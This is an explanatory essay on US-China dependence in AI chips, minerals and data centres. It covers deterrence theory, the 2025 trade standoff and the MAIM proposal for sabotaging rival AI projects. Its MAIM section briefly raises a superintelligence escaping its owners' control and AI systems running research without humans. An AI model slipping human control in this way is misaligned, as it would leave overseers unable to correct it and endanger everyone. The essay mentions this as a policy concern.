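# AI computing infrastructure and détente between rival powers: mutual dependence, credible retaliation and guardrails against automated escalation

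## What détente and deterrence mean, and who controls the supply of AI computing power

Compute is the processing power that companies and governments use to train and run AI systems, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. The United States has the most, followed by China. The two are military and economic rivals, yet neither can produce advanced compute alone. American firms design most of the chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and Chinese plants refine much of the metal used in the equipment around them. Each government has used its part of the supply chain against the other, most sharply in the chip and rare-earth standoff of 2025. This mutual dependence might also give both a reason for restraint, as fear of nuclear war did for the United States and the Soviet Union.

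### Détente and deterrence

Détente is a managed easing of tension between rivals who remain rivals. The standard case is the US-Soviet relationship of the 1970s. The two governments signed their first treaties limiting nuclear arms and expanded trade, especially in American grain. In 1975 they joined 33 other states in signing the Helsinki Final Act, which accepted Europe's post-war borders and committed the signatories to respect human rights. Both kept and modernised arsenals that could destroy the other, and they backed opposing sides in African wars. American support for détente declined as Soviet involvement in Africa grew, and Congress made normal trade terms conditional on freer emigration from the Soviet Union. Little of the détente survived after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and President Jimmy Carter responded by embargoing grain sales and asking the Senate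 to postpone a second arms treaty. Trade had never done much to restrain the rivalry, because the Soviet Union supplied almost nothing essential to American industry, whereas China today supplies a good deal.

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by making the consequences look too severe or success look too unlikely. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation, such as answering a nuclear attack with a nuclear attack. Deterrence by denial makes an attack less likely to succeed. For example, anti-ship missiles along a coast may discourage an invasion because the landing would probably fail, even if the defender could never hit the invader's cities.

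Punishment in particular depends on credibility, the degree to which the other side believes a state will carry out a threat or promise. In 1961 the French president Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. France kept its own nuclear force partly because de Gaulle doubted that it would.

Strategists also ask how weapons change the incentives on both sides. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Bombers parked in the open weaken it, because whoever attacks first can destroy the other's planes on the ground, while missile submarines hidden at sea strengthen it. Arms-race stability means that neither side gains by rapidly building up its capabilities. Missile defences can upset it, because one side's interceptors give the other a reason to build more missiles to get past them.

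### The supply chain, from minerals to the cloud

A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain that few suppliers control and that buyers cannot replace quickly. The AI supply chain has several, and different parties control them.

**Minerals.** AI processors are mostly silicon, but the equipment around them needs small amounts of gallium for lasers and some specialised chips, germanium for optical fibre, and rare earths for the magnets in disk drives and motors. China produced 99 percent of the world's primary gallium in 2025, according to the US Geological Survey data sheet *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026); the United States has produced none since 1987. For the rare earths used in magnets, China accounts for around 60 percent of mining, above 90 percent of refining and almost 95 percent of permanent magnet production, according to the International Energy Agency's *New projects, partnerships and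 policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. Opening mines elsewhere would therefore address only the smaller part of the problem, because refining and magnet production are more concentrated in China than mining is.

Gallium is probably the easier of the two to replace, because so little is needed. The United States consumed about 19 tonnes in 2025. A single plant that the aluminium company Alcoa plans in Western Australia is meant to produce 100 tonnes a year, according to Project Blue's *From dependence to optionality*. Its backers have made the final investment decision, AlCircle's *Australia, Japan and the US back Alcoa's gallium project* reports. But raw gallium still needs purifying, and the IEA's 2026 minerals outlook notes that only one or two specialised firms outside China sell the equipment for the highest grades.

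Magnets will take longer. Building a full chain from mine to magnet outside China will take "years, not months", according to CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. The IEA finds that planned magnet production outside the dominant supplier would use only about a third of the rare earths that mines outside it are expected to yield by 2035. Refineries also cost from 20 to over 150 percent more to build outside the dominant supplier. Exports continue for now. China has suspended its ban on gallium and germanium sales to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to the state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). It has also extended a pause on its newer rare-earth controls until January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

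**Chipmaking machines.** Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the commercial machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which the densest chips require. ASML has never sold one in China because the Dutch government, under pressure from Washington, has not licensed the sale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, concluded in a September 2026 report on the Chinese chip designer Huawei that China would probably not have its own advanced machines until after 2030. The United States has no substitute for ASML either, so its leverage over the supply of these machines depends on Dutch consent and on the American parts inside them.

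A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Almost all the computing power behind notable AI models comes from chips made by one foundry, TSMC in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. SMIC, its main Chinese counterpart, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips, and Epoch AI expects the twofold gap to last through 2030. Moving production to America is slow. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, on an older process than its best one at home. Both rivals therefore rely on factories on an island that China claims as its own, though not equally. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks.

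**Memory.** An AI chip spends much of its time moving data, so makers place stacks of very fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the supply. Chinese HBM is two generations behind, and its scarcity is currently the main limit on Huawei's output. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory and on slower domestic kinds. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made HBM, its output of compute could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. But China is catching up in memory. In the same analysis, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory shrinks from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

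**Chip design.** Nvidia leads, and three other American firms, Google, Amazon and AMD, also design large numbers of AI chips. Huawei is China's leading designer. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, they would provide less than 4 percent as much computing power, or 880,000 H100-equivalents against Nvidia's 23 million. The unit is based on the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch puts Huawei three to four years behind until at least 2030, and Huawei's software is also less mature. Imports would close the gap faster than domestic production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million Nvidia H200 chips, if Washington allowed their sale in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029.

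The United States controls most of the world's data centre capacity and also builds quickly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimated the time from project approval to running chips in ten countries, not including China. The United Arab Emirates was fastest at about 22 months, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. These figures leave out early planning and land permits, and individual projects vary widely. OpenAI, for example, powered the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in thirteen months. Replacing a destroyed data centre would presumably take about two years, if its owner could get the chips.

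**Electricity** is the stage of the supply chain where China is strongest. Its power plants generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as America's in 2024, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that it will have enough power and land to run all the chips it is likely to make. American developers often wait years for a grid connection. Large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive, and sometimes five, and many of their critical parts come from China. Developers who instead burn gas on site wait two to three years or more for large turbines.

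**Cloud access.** A company without its own data centre can rent compute over the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all of their compute this way, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies also rent, and Epoch AI says US export controls generally permit them to use chips in data centres outside China, subject to end-use restrictions and sanctions screening. This stage is the quickest to cut off because a provider can close an account at once. The customer must then find spare capacity with another provider or spend about two years building a data centre.

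### How much compute each country has

Estimates of national shares depend on what the estimator counts.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute by the country where it ended up, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Advanced AI computing clusters by location, 2025 | about 75% | 14% | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| AI compute by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five largest cloud and internet firms only) | just over 5% | Epoch AI |

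The ownership figure for China omits smuggled chips and rented foreign capacity. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share to about 8 percent. Secrecy also lowers the count, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's data on computing clusters, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound. The exact Chinese figure is uncertain, but no plausible correction brings it near the American total, and the American lead remains roughly five to one or more.

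The largest AI data centers are all in the United States. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee follows at 946 and OpenAI's Abilene site at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, so the order is uncertain. Epoch ranks Colossus 2 first by computing capacity. Microsoft plans a site in Wisconsin that would reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

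Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 percent of its computing capacity, which shows how much electricity China uses to make up for weaker chips. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is larger, at about 130,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count.

### Three questions about restraint

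Whether all this can support a détente breaks down into three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others.

Political scientists use the term "weaponized interdependence" for using control over a shared network or supply chain to coerce those who depend on it. A government that could cut off its rival's chips or magnets may hold back for fear of losing something in return. But each cut-off, or threat of one, also gives the target a reason to build a substitute, so this fear can last roughly no longer than the replacement times above.

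No court can make the United States or China keep a promise to limit AI, so an agreement would depend on each believing that the other would notice cheating and retaliate. That requires verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, and a threat that is still credible years after the signing.

Armed forces increasingly use decision-support systems, software that assesses a situation or recommends actions to a commander, who still makes the decision. If this software speeds up both sides at once, a crisis could escalate before diplomats have time to talk, even though neither side intended it. Such inadvertent escalation could lead to war even between governments with strong economic reasons to avoid one.

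## How mutual dependence on chips and minerals restrains rivals, and how that restraint wears out

A government that relies on a rival for chips or magnets will hold back from a hostile act while it expects to gain less from the act than it would lose if the rival responded by cutting off supplies. The act might be an embargo, an attack on data centres or an invasion. The expected gain and loss both depend on the act, so a loss large enough to prevent a new round of export controls may be far too small to prevent a war over territory.

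Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's distinction between sensitivity and vulnerability, in *Power and Interdependence* (1977), helps in estimating L. Sensitivity is the harm a cut-off does before a country has time to adjust, and vulnerability is the harm that remains afterwards. A car plant that runs out of magnets within weeks is sensitive. It is also vulnerable if, years later, it still cannot buy magnets elsewhere or build motors without them. *China–US Relations After Trump's Beijing Visit* (Sun, 2026) attributes the present caution between Washington and Beijing to this kind of vulnerability and gives little credit to trade itself.

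Substitutes reduce L, and a threat to cut off supplies makes them worth paying for. While imports seem safe, a manufacturer has little reason to pay extra for magnets from a new domestic refinery. After a threat, its government may subsidise the refinery, guarantee a minimum price and build a stockpile. Carrying out the threat reduces L even faster, because the new producers no longer have to compete with cheap imports. Anyone who hopes to use chip supply as leverage for an AI treaty faces the same problem.

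### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose L starts at 100 and falls by 20 percent a year, while G stays at 40. After t years, L = 100 × 0.8^t. L is just under 41 after four years, and restraint fails a few weeks later when L drops below 40.

Each doubling of G brings the end of restraint forward by about three years, so a crisis that raised G to 80 would end it after only one year. A government may also suspect that its rival would not go through with a cut-off, because cutting off a customer hurts the supplier's own exporters. If it puts the chance of a cut-off at one half, its expected loss starts at 50 instead of 100 and falls to 40 after a year.

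Now suppose the rival replaces its imports faster, so that its own L falls by 35 percent a year.

| Years elapsed | L of the slower state | L of the faster state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 65 |
| 2 | 64 | 42 |
| 3 | 51 | 27 |
| 4 | 41 | 18 |

The faster state is free to act soon after the second year. For the next two years it can threaten a rival that still has a great deal to lose, and the slower state can foresee this. At the end of year two, a hostile act would bring the slower state a gain of 40 and a loss of 64, so it would ordinarily hold back. But if it expects to lose more than 24 from the coming coercion, and thinks that acting now would prevent it, it does better to act. Unequal progress can therefore lead the state that is still dependent to abandon restraint early.

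Actual dependence may fall much more slowly than in the example. In 2010 China held back rare-earth shipments to Japan after the Japanese coast guard arrested a Chinese fishing captain near the disputed Senkaku Islands. Japan responded by financing the Australian miner Lynas, building stockpiles and paying manufacturers to use less. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over the next decade or so, or only three or four percent a year. Import share is a crude measure of L, and Japan was acting almost alone, so a larger group of countries with more money might well reduce its dependence faster.

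### Theories of trade and war

Norman Angell gave the best-known version of the claim that trade makes war unprofitable. In *The Great Illusion* (1910), he argued that an industrial country's wealth is largely credit and commerce, which an invader would destroy by seizing them. He thought war would be futile, though he is often remembered as having thought it impossible. Richard Rosecrance added in *The Rise of the Trading State* (1986) that countries could now buy most of what they had once conquered. In the model, trade raises L, and it lowers G because there is less worth taking by force.

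The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that leaders act on the trade they expect in future, whatever its present volume. His argument, made in a 1996 article and at length in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), can be put as a formula. Let B be the benefit of continued trade, C the loss if trade ends after the economy has come to depend on it, and p the leaders' estimate of the chance that it will continue. The expected value of trade is then pB − (1 − p)C. If B and C are both 100, a p of 0.9 gives a value of 80, a strong reason for peace. A p of 0.3 gives −40. The country is just as dependent as before, but its leaders may now prefer war to waiting for trade to be cut off.

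Japan in 1941 best fits Copeland's argument. It bought around 80 percent of its oil from the United States, and its navy had perhaps two years of reserves when Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in July, which stopped the sales. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. The embargo was meant to restrain Japan, but once it took effect, Japan had already suffered most of the loss L and had little left to protect by holding back. A threat to cut off supplies restrains a rival only while the supplies still flow and the rival believes that good behaviour will keep them flowing.

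In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman shifted attention from the volume of trade to the shape of the network that carries it. They observed that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub, and the institutions to use it, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main examples were financial messaging and the internet. After 2001, Washington traced terrorist funds using data from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and Europe.

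American chip controls work in the same way. As Natalucci and Rebucci explain in *Chips & tokens at the fault lines* (2026), the Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US jurisdiction to foreign-made goods produced with American technology, and every modern chip depends at some stage on American design software or tools. China's method is simpler: because it dominates rare earth refining, it can restrict global supply at its own border.

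Angell's reasoning suggests that heavy trade between the United States and China should keep the peace. Copeland would look at whether each government expects that trade to last, and each new export control gives them reason to doubt that it will. Farrell and Newman's argument implies that both governments have a motive to bypass hubs that the other controls. Copeland's account is probably the most useful of the three here, because it explains how the same dependence can restrain a government in one year and provoke it in another.

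### What the statistics and 1914 add

Political scientists have tested the effect of trade on conflict with large datasets that track pairs of countries year by year. They usually look for militarised disputes, which range from explicit threats of force to full war. John Oneal and Bruce Russett (1997) analysed about 21,000 yearly observations of country pairs from 1950 to 1985. They measured trade as a share of GDP and used the figure for the less dependent country in each pair, since it is freer to start a fight. Pairs with more trade had fewer disputes. In *Triangulating Peace* (2001), Russett and Oneal extended the data back to the 1880s and estimated that the yearly risk of a dispute fell by roughly 40 percent when trade dependence rose by one standard deviation.

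Katherine Barbieri (1996) found instead that pairs of countries closely connected by trade had more disputes between 1870 and 1938. Conflict can also affect trade, because countries on bad terms trade less. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny (2004) estimated the effects in both directions at once and no longer found an effect of trade on conflict. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett (2010) controlled more carefully for countries' size and the distance between them, and again found that trade reduces conflict.

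The most relevant study is by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig (2008). Using conflicts from 1950 to 2000, they found that trade between two countries made war between them less likely, while each country's trade with the rest of the world made it more likely. A country with many trading partners loses less by fighting any one of them. This matches the model's prediction for a state that finds substitutes, and it suggests that diversification has a security drawback as well as a benefit.

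On balance, the evidence suggests that trade moderately reduces conflict between countries. But this effect is an average over many pairs of countries, most of them very unlike two nuclear-armed rivals. Total trade is also a poor measure of dependence on a chokepoint, because a few tonnes of gallium add almost nothing to the total.

The standard counter-example to the theory that mutual dependence restrains rivals is 1914. Britain was Germany's largest export market, and London firms insured much of the German merchant fleet, yet the two countries went to war. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu (2012) replied that the war began among the less integrated states of eastern Europe, with Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and drew in the main trading powers through their alliances. This partly defends the theory, but it offers little reassurance about a rivalry in which war is most likely to start over a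 third party, Taiwan.

Britain had even planned something close to weaponized interdependence. Nicholas Lambert's *Planning Armageddon* (2012) describes an Admiralty scheme to wreck the German economy quickly through British control of shipping, insurance, communications and finance. The government began it in August 1914 but retreated within weeks, as the damage to neutral American trade and to Britain's own commerce became clear. A slower naval blockade then cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates, which it needed for explosives and fertiliser. German chemists expanded the new Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and the war went on for four years. An estimate of Germany's L based on its 1913 nitrate imports would have been much too high.

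### Whether chip factories protect Taiwan

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" in his 2001 book of that name. The idea is that China will not attack Taiwan because it needs the island's chips, and that the United States will defend Taiwan for the same reason.

China would certainly lose a great deal in a war over Taiwan. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that such a war would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of global output, and that first-year losses would be nearly 17 percent of GDP for China and nearly 7 percent for the United States. Much of the damage would come from lost chip production, along with sanctions and disrupted shipping.

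But American policy has been reducing what China would lose if a war closed TSMC's factories. Since November 2024 Washington has stopped TSMC from making advanced AI processors, the most valuable chips, for Chinese customers, so China no longer has that supply to lose. Such a war would also stop nearly all production of American AI chips, while Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, is on the mainland. China would be poorer, and Huawei would still need foreign memory, but the American lead in new compute would shrink. A government that cared mainly about relative power might even count the smaller American lead as part of G.

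China would not gain working chip factories by conquering Taiwan. The factories depend on Dutch machine parts, Japanese chemicals and constant contact with foreign engineers, and TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave them inoperable. In "Broken Nest" (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories if China invaded. That threat is hard to believe, because Taiwan would have to ruin its own economy after deterrence had already failed. It also adds little deterrence if China could not run the factories anyway.

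Beijing claimed Taiwan for decades before the island had an important chip industry, and its reasons are mostly political. The chip factories probably make an unprovoked attack less attractive in ordinary years, but they would matter much less if Chinese leaders believed that Taiwan was about to declare formal independence. American dependence on Taiwan's factories is likely to decline as TSMC expands in Arizona, and some Taiwanese fear that Washington's commitment will decline with it. For both reasons, the factories can only supplement military deterrence.

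### The standoff of 2025

The trade war of 2025 showed each government how much damage the other could do. Donald Trump imposed a 10 percent tariff on all Chinese imports within days of his inauguration, doubled it in March and announced a further 34 percent on 2 April. Two days later Beijing matched the 34 percent and began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths. By mid-April American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent, and China had raised its new tariffs on American goods to 125 percent.

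The licences had the quicker effect. Kelly and Hirson write in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium* that China's withholding of rare earths and magnets shut down key production lines in the United States and Europe and forced Trump to negotiate. In Geneva in May, the two sides cut most of the new tariffs for 90 days. The truce nearly collapsed within weeks. The United States warned companies around the world that using Huawei's chips would violate its export controls, China tightened its rare-earth licensing, and the United States cut off exports of ethane and aircraft parts to China.

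Further talks in London and Stockholm went beyond tariffs. Washington eased its restrictions on chip-design software and in August approved some sales by Nvidia and AMD to China in return for a share of the revenue. China kept its April licensing rules. The United States was now trading technology controls, which earlier administrations had treated as a matter of national security, for access to magnets.

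The Council on Foreign Relations' *Weaponizing Interdependence* recounts that the European Union accepted high American tariffs that same summer without retaliating, and cited its dependence on the United States for defence as the reason. Europe has a formidable chokepoint of its own in ASML but did not use it, which suggests that controlling a chokepoint gives a state little power to deter if it depends on the other side for something more important.

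On 29 September the Commerce Department issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions from blacklisted companies to any foreign firm at least half owned by them. Firms such as Huawei had been obtaining American technology through unlisted subsidiaries. China replied on 9 October with its most comprehensive export controls to date. They covered foreign-made goods containing even 0.1 percent of Chinese rare earths by value, much as American rules cover chips made abroad, and provided for case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and for AI with military uses. The next day Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. China-US Focus' *From Edgy Truce to Tricky Détente* (2025), published the same day, argued that the two countries' evenly matched economic weapons might produce a lasting détente.

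That looked badly timed for about three weeks, until Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The two governments then suspended the Affiliates Rule and the October mineral controls for a year and extended the tariff truce, but neither revoked its rules. Natalucci and Rebucci compare this to keeping warheads on alert while agreeing not to launch them.

### What the 2026 summits added

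Trump visited Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but the trade terms were more modest. China would buy an initial 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year of American farm products through 2028, on top of earlier soybean commitments. China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* reports that the Chinese commerce ministry did not confirm these figures and left the talks on rare earths out of its statement. The governments also agreed to set up a Board of Trade for non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment.

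Xi visited Washington in September, and the two sides agreed to continue work on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods. The White House said China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, as Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. The two sides also extended their truce, but only by two months. AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026) reports that until 10 January 2027 China will forgo a 24 percent tariff, keep a 10 percent tariff, and continue to waive export controls on certain critical minerals. Beijing also warned that it might adjust its tariffs if Washington found a new legal basis for the tariffs that American courts had struck down.

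The leaders reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or technology at their third meeting, in Shenzhen in November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Neither country depends critically on the other for aircraft, soybeans or coal, which makes these goods easy to trade but also means they add little to L. The mineral waivers matter far more, and China now renews them only a few months at a time. In Copeland's terms, this keeps p low, because American manufacturers cannot plan on supplies beyond January.

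### Restraint, or time to prepare

Natalucci and Rebucci argue that mutual vulnerability now restrains both the United States and China, a condition they call economic mutually assured destruction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. As their argument predicts, in 2025 both countries escalated, showed that they could do comparable harm, and then stood down with their legal powers intact. On the older view that the United States alone holds the decisive chokepoints, China should have given way or retaliated only symbolically. Natalucci and Rebucci also counted mentions of export restrictions in companies' earnings calls. American technology controls dominated these mentions until late 2024, but by the end of 2025 Chinese rare-earth controls were within ten percentage points of them.

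This is good evidence that China can retaliate effectively, but weaker evidence that the threat of retaliation deters. If it did, provocations should become rarer once each side knows what the other can do. Yet Washington issued the Affiliates Rule almost six months after China's first rare-earth licences, when American factories had already felt the shortage. The rule had been in preparation for some time, and Kelly and Hirson note how poorly the administration coordinates its China policy. The G and L model treats a state as a single decision-maker, but in practice an agency that considers mainly G can act before anyone in the White House has considered L.

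The truce has other possible explanations. American shares, bonds and the dollar all fell sharply in April 2025, and Trump faced midterm elections in 2026. China's economy was weak. These pressures made L feel larger, but they could ease long before the physical dependence does.

Kelly and Hirson accept that mutual vulnerability holds the truce together, but they think both governments are using the time to escape that vulnerability. Just before Busan, Washington announced deals with American companies and allies to replace Chinese rare earths. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised results in 18 to 24 months, which would mean between spring and autumn 2027. Under its new Five-Year Plan, China is putting more effort into self-sufficiency in key technologies, and its leaders are increasingly confident that they can break the American hold on advanced chips within several years.

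Outside estimates are slower for both sides. Natalucci and Rebucci cite assessments that meaningful independence in rare-earth processing is at least five years away, and that China needs 5 to 10 years to produce its own chip-design software or extreme ultraviolet machines. They therefore expect several years of "unstable stability", with flare-ups that end in de-escalation. If the estimates are right, the two arguments are compatible, because mutual vulnerability restrains both sides now while their investments reduce it. The danger in the worked example, where one side becomes independent well before the other, also depends on what leaders believe. If Beijing believed Bessent's timetable, it would have a reason to use its mineral leverage before the end of 2027.

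Nvidia's H200 shows how far China will go to reduce its dependence. The H200 is an older processor, but it is better than any China can make in quantity. After Busan, Trump said he would allow its sale to approved Chinese customers, and Washington eased its licensing policy in January 2026. The sales could be justified in terms of L, because China would have more to lose from a cut-off if its AI industry ran on American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said openly in July 2025 that the aim of selling lesser chips was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

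Beijing declined to become dependent on American chips. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but in July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. In August ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each. Most of each company's allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

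By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so these chips amount to roughly two-thirds of the compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. Chinese companies badly want that compute, but their government is forgoing it now to protect the market for domestic chips and so reduce what Washington could take away later.

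Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why. That was about 2 percent of its reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion that quarter. Nvidia, the American company best placed to lobby for stable relations, therefore has little Chinese revenue left to protect, although it would still like to win the market back.

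The United States has meanwhile moved to restrict rented compute. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule on 15 November to restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit corresponds to roughly 760 of them, far fewer than are used to train leading models.

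The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American-owned operators. It took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Trump's comments suggest that fear of Chinese retaliation delayed an earlier measure. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was late in restricting chip sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Yet the administration later issued the much broader remote-access rule just as Trump was leaving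 for Asia to meet Xi.

China's mineral waivers expire on 10 January, five weeks before the licensing deadline. Renewal despite the new rule would be better evidence of mutual restraint than anything that happened in 2025. It would not be conclusive, because Beijing has left 600,000 American chips in a warehouse and may not greatly mind losing access to more of them abroad.

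## Threatening a rival's data centres and AI projects as a form of deterrence

An embargo on chips or magnets takes months to slow a rival's AI development, and it doesn't affect data centres that already have their chips. A government that feared an imminent breakthrough might want something quicker, such as sabotaging the project or bombing its data centre. Some strategists hope that the threat of such attacks alone would stop the United States and China from racing for dominance. The argument was purely theoretical until 2026, when Iranian drones knocked out three Amazon data centres in the Gulf.

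### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang named the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. MAIM is a deterrence regime in which states would sabotage any rival AI project that threatened to give its owner dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

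The concern is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might learn to track every enemy missile submarine or build effective missile defences, and so escape nuclear retaliation. A state that built it and lost control of it would endanger everyone. Either prospect gives rivals a reason to act before the project is finished. Similarly, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

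They worry most about reaching superintelligence through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that works at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A six-month lead at the start would then be worth five years of ordinary progress, so a rival only slightly behind might still panic.

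The threatened response escalates from espionage to covert sabotage of a model's training, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and then to physical attacks on the buildings. The final step is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

Much of the proposal is about keeping these steps from turning into a war. Governments would tell each other in advance what they might do at each step, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general attack. They would build large data centres far from cities. They would stop smugglers from supplying chips to reckless regimes, and they would accept inspections, so that a rival could tell a dangerous project from a site that only runs chatbots. They would also agree not to fortify their data centres,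 on the model of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which Washington and Moscow limited missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation. Under the proposal, the standoff would be a stopgap until states had better ways of checking on each other.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, though the resemblance is fairly loose.

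Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attacker by destroying its cities, whereas MAIM mainly threatens denial, in that a state racing for dominance would lose its AI project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute favours an international halt to frontier AI development. Its essay *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, tests MAIM against seven conditions for deterrence. It must be impossible to commit the forbidden act without crossing a red line, and others must be able to explain that line beforehand and detect when it is crossed. The threatening state must have both the means and the will to act. The threatened loss must exceed the expected gain, and the other side must care about losses at all.

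The threat of sabotage deters a state from racing for dominance in AI only if the sabotage is likely enough to work. Let G be what the state would gain from dominance, L the extra loss it would suffer if rivals sabotaged its project compared with stopping voluntarily, and p the chance that the sabotage works. Racing is a worse choice than stopping only if pL > (1 − p)G, which means p > G/(G + L). If dominance is worth ten times the extra loss, the sabotage must have more than about a 91 percent chance of working. The extra loss may be close to zero, since Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation argue that a state which halts its own AI development gives up much the same thing as a state whose project is wrecked. In that case, almost any chance of success makes racing worthwhile.

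Threatening things other than AI raises L. If L were ten times G, a 9 percent chance of carrying out the threat would be enough to deter the rival. But such a threat deters by punishment, which carries the risks of a wider war, and the MIRI essay concludes that MAIM would probably have to rely on punishment.

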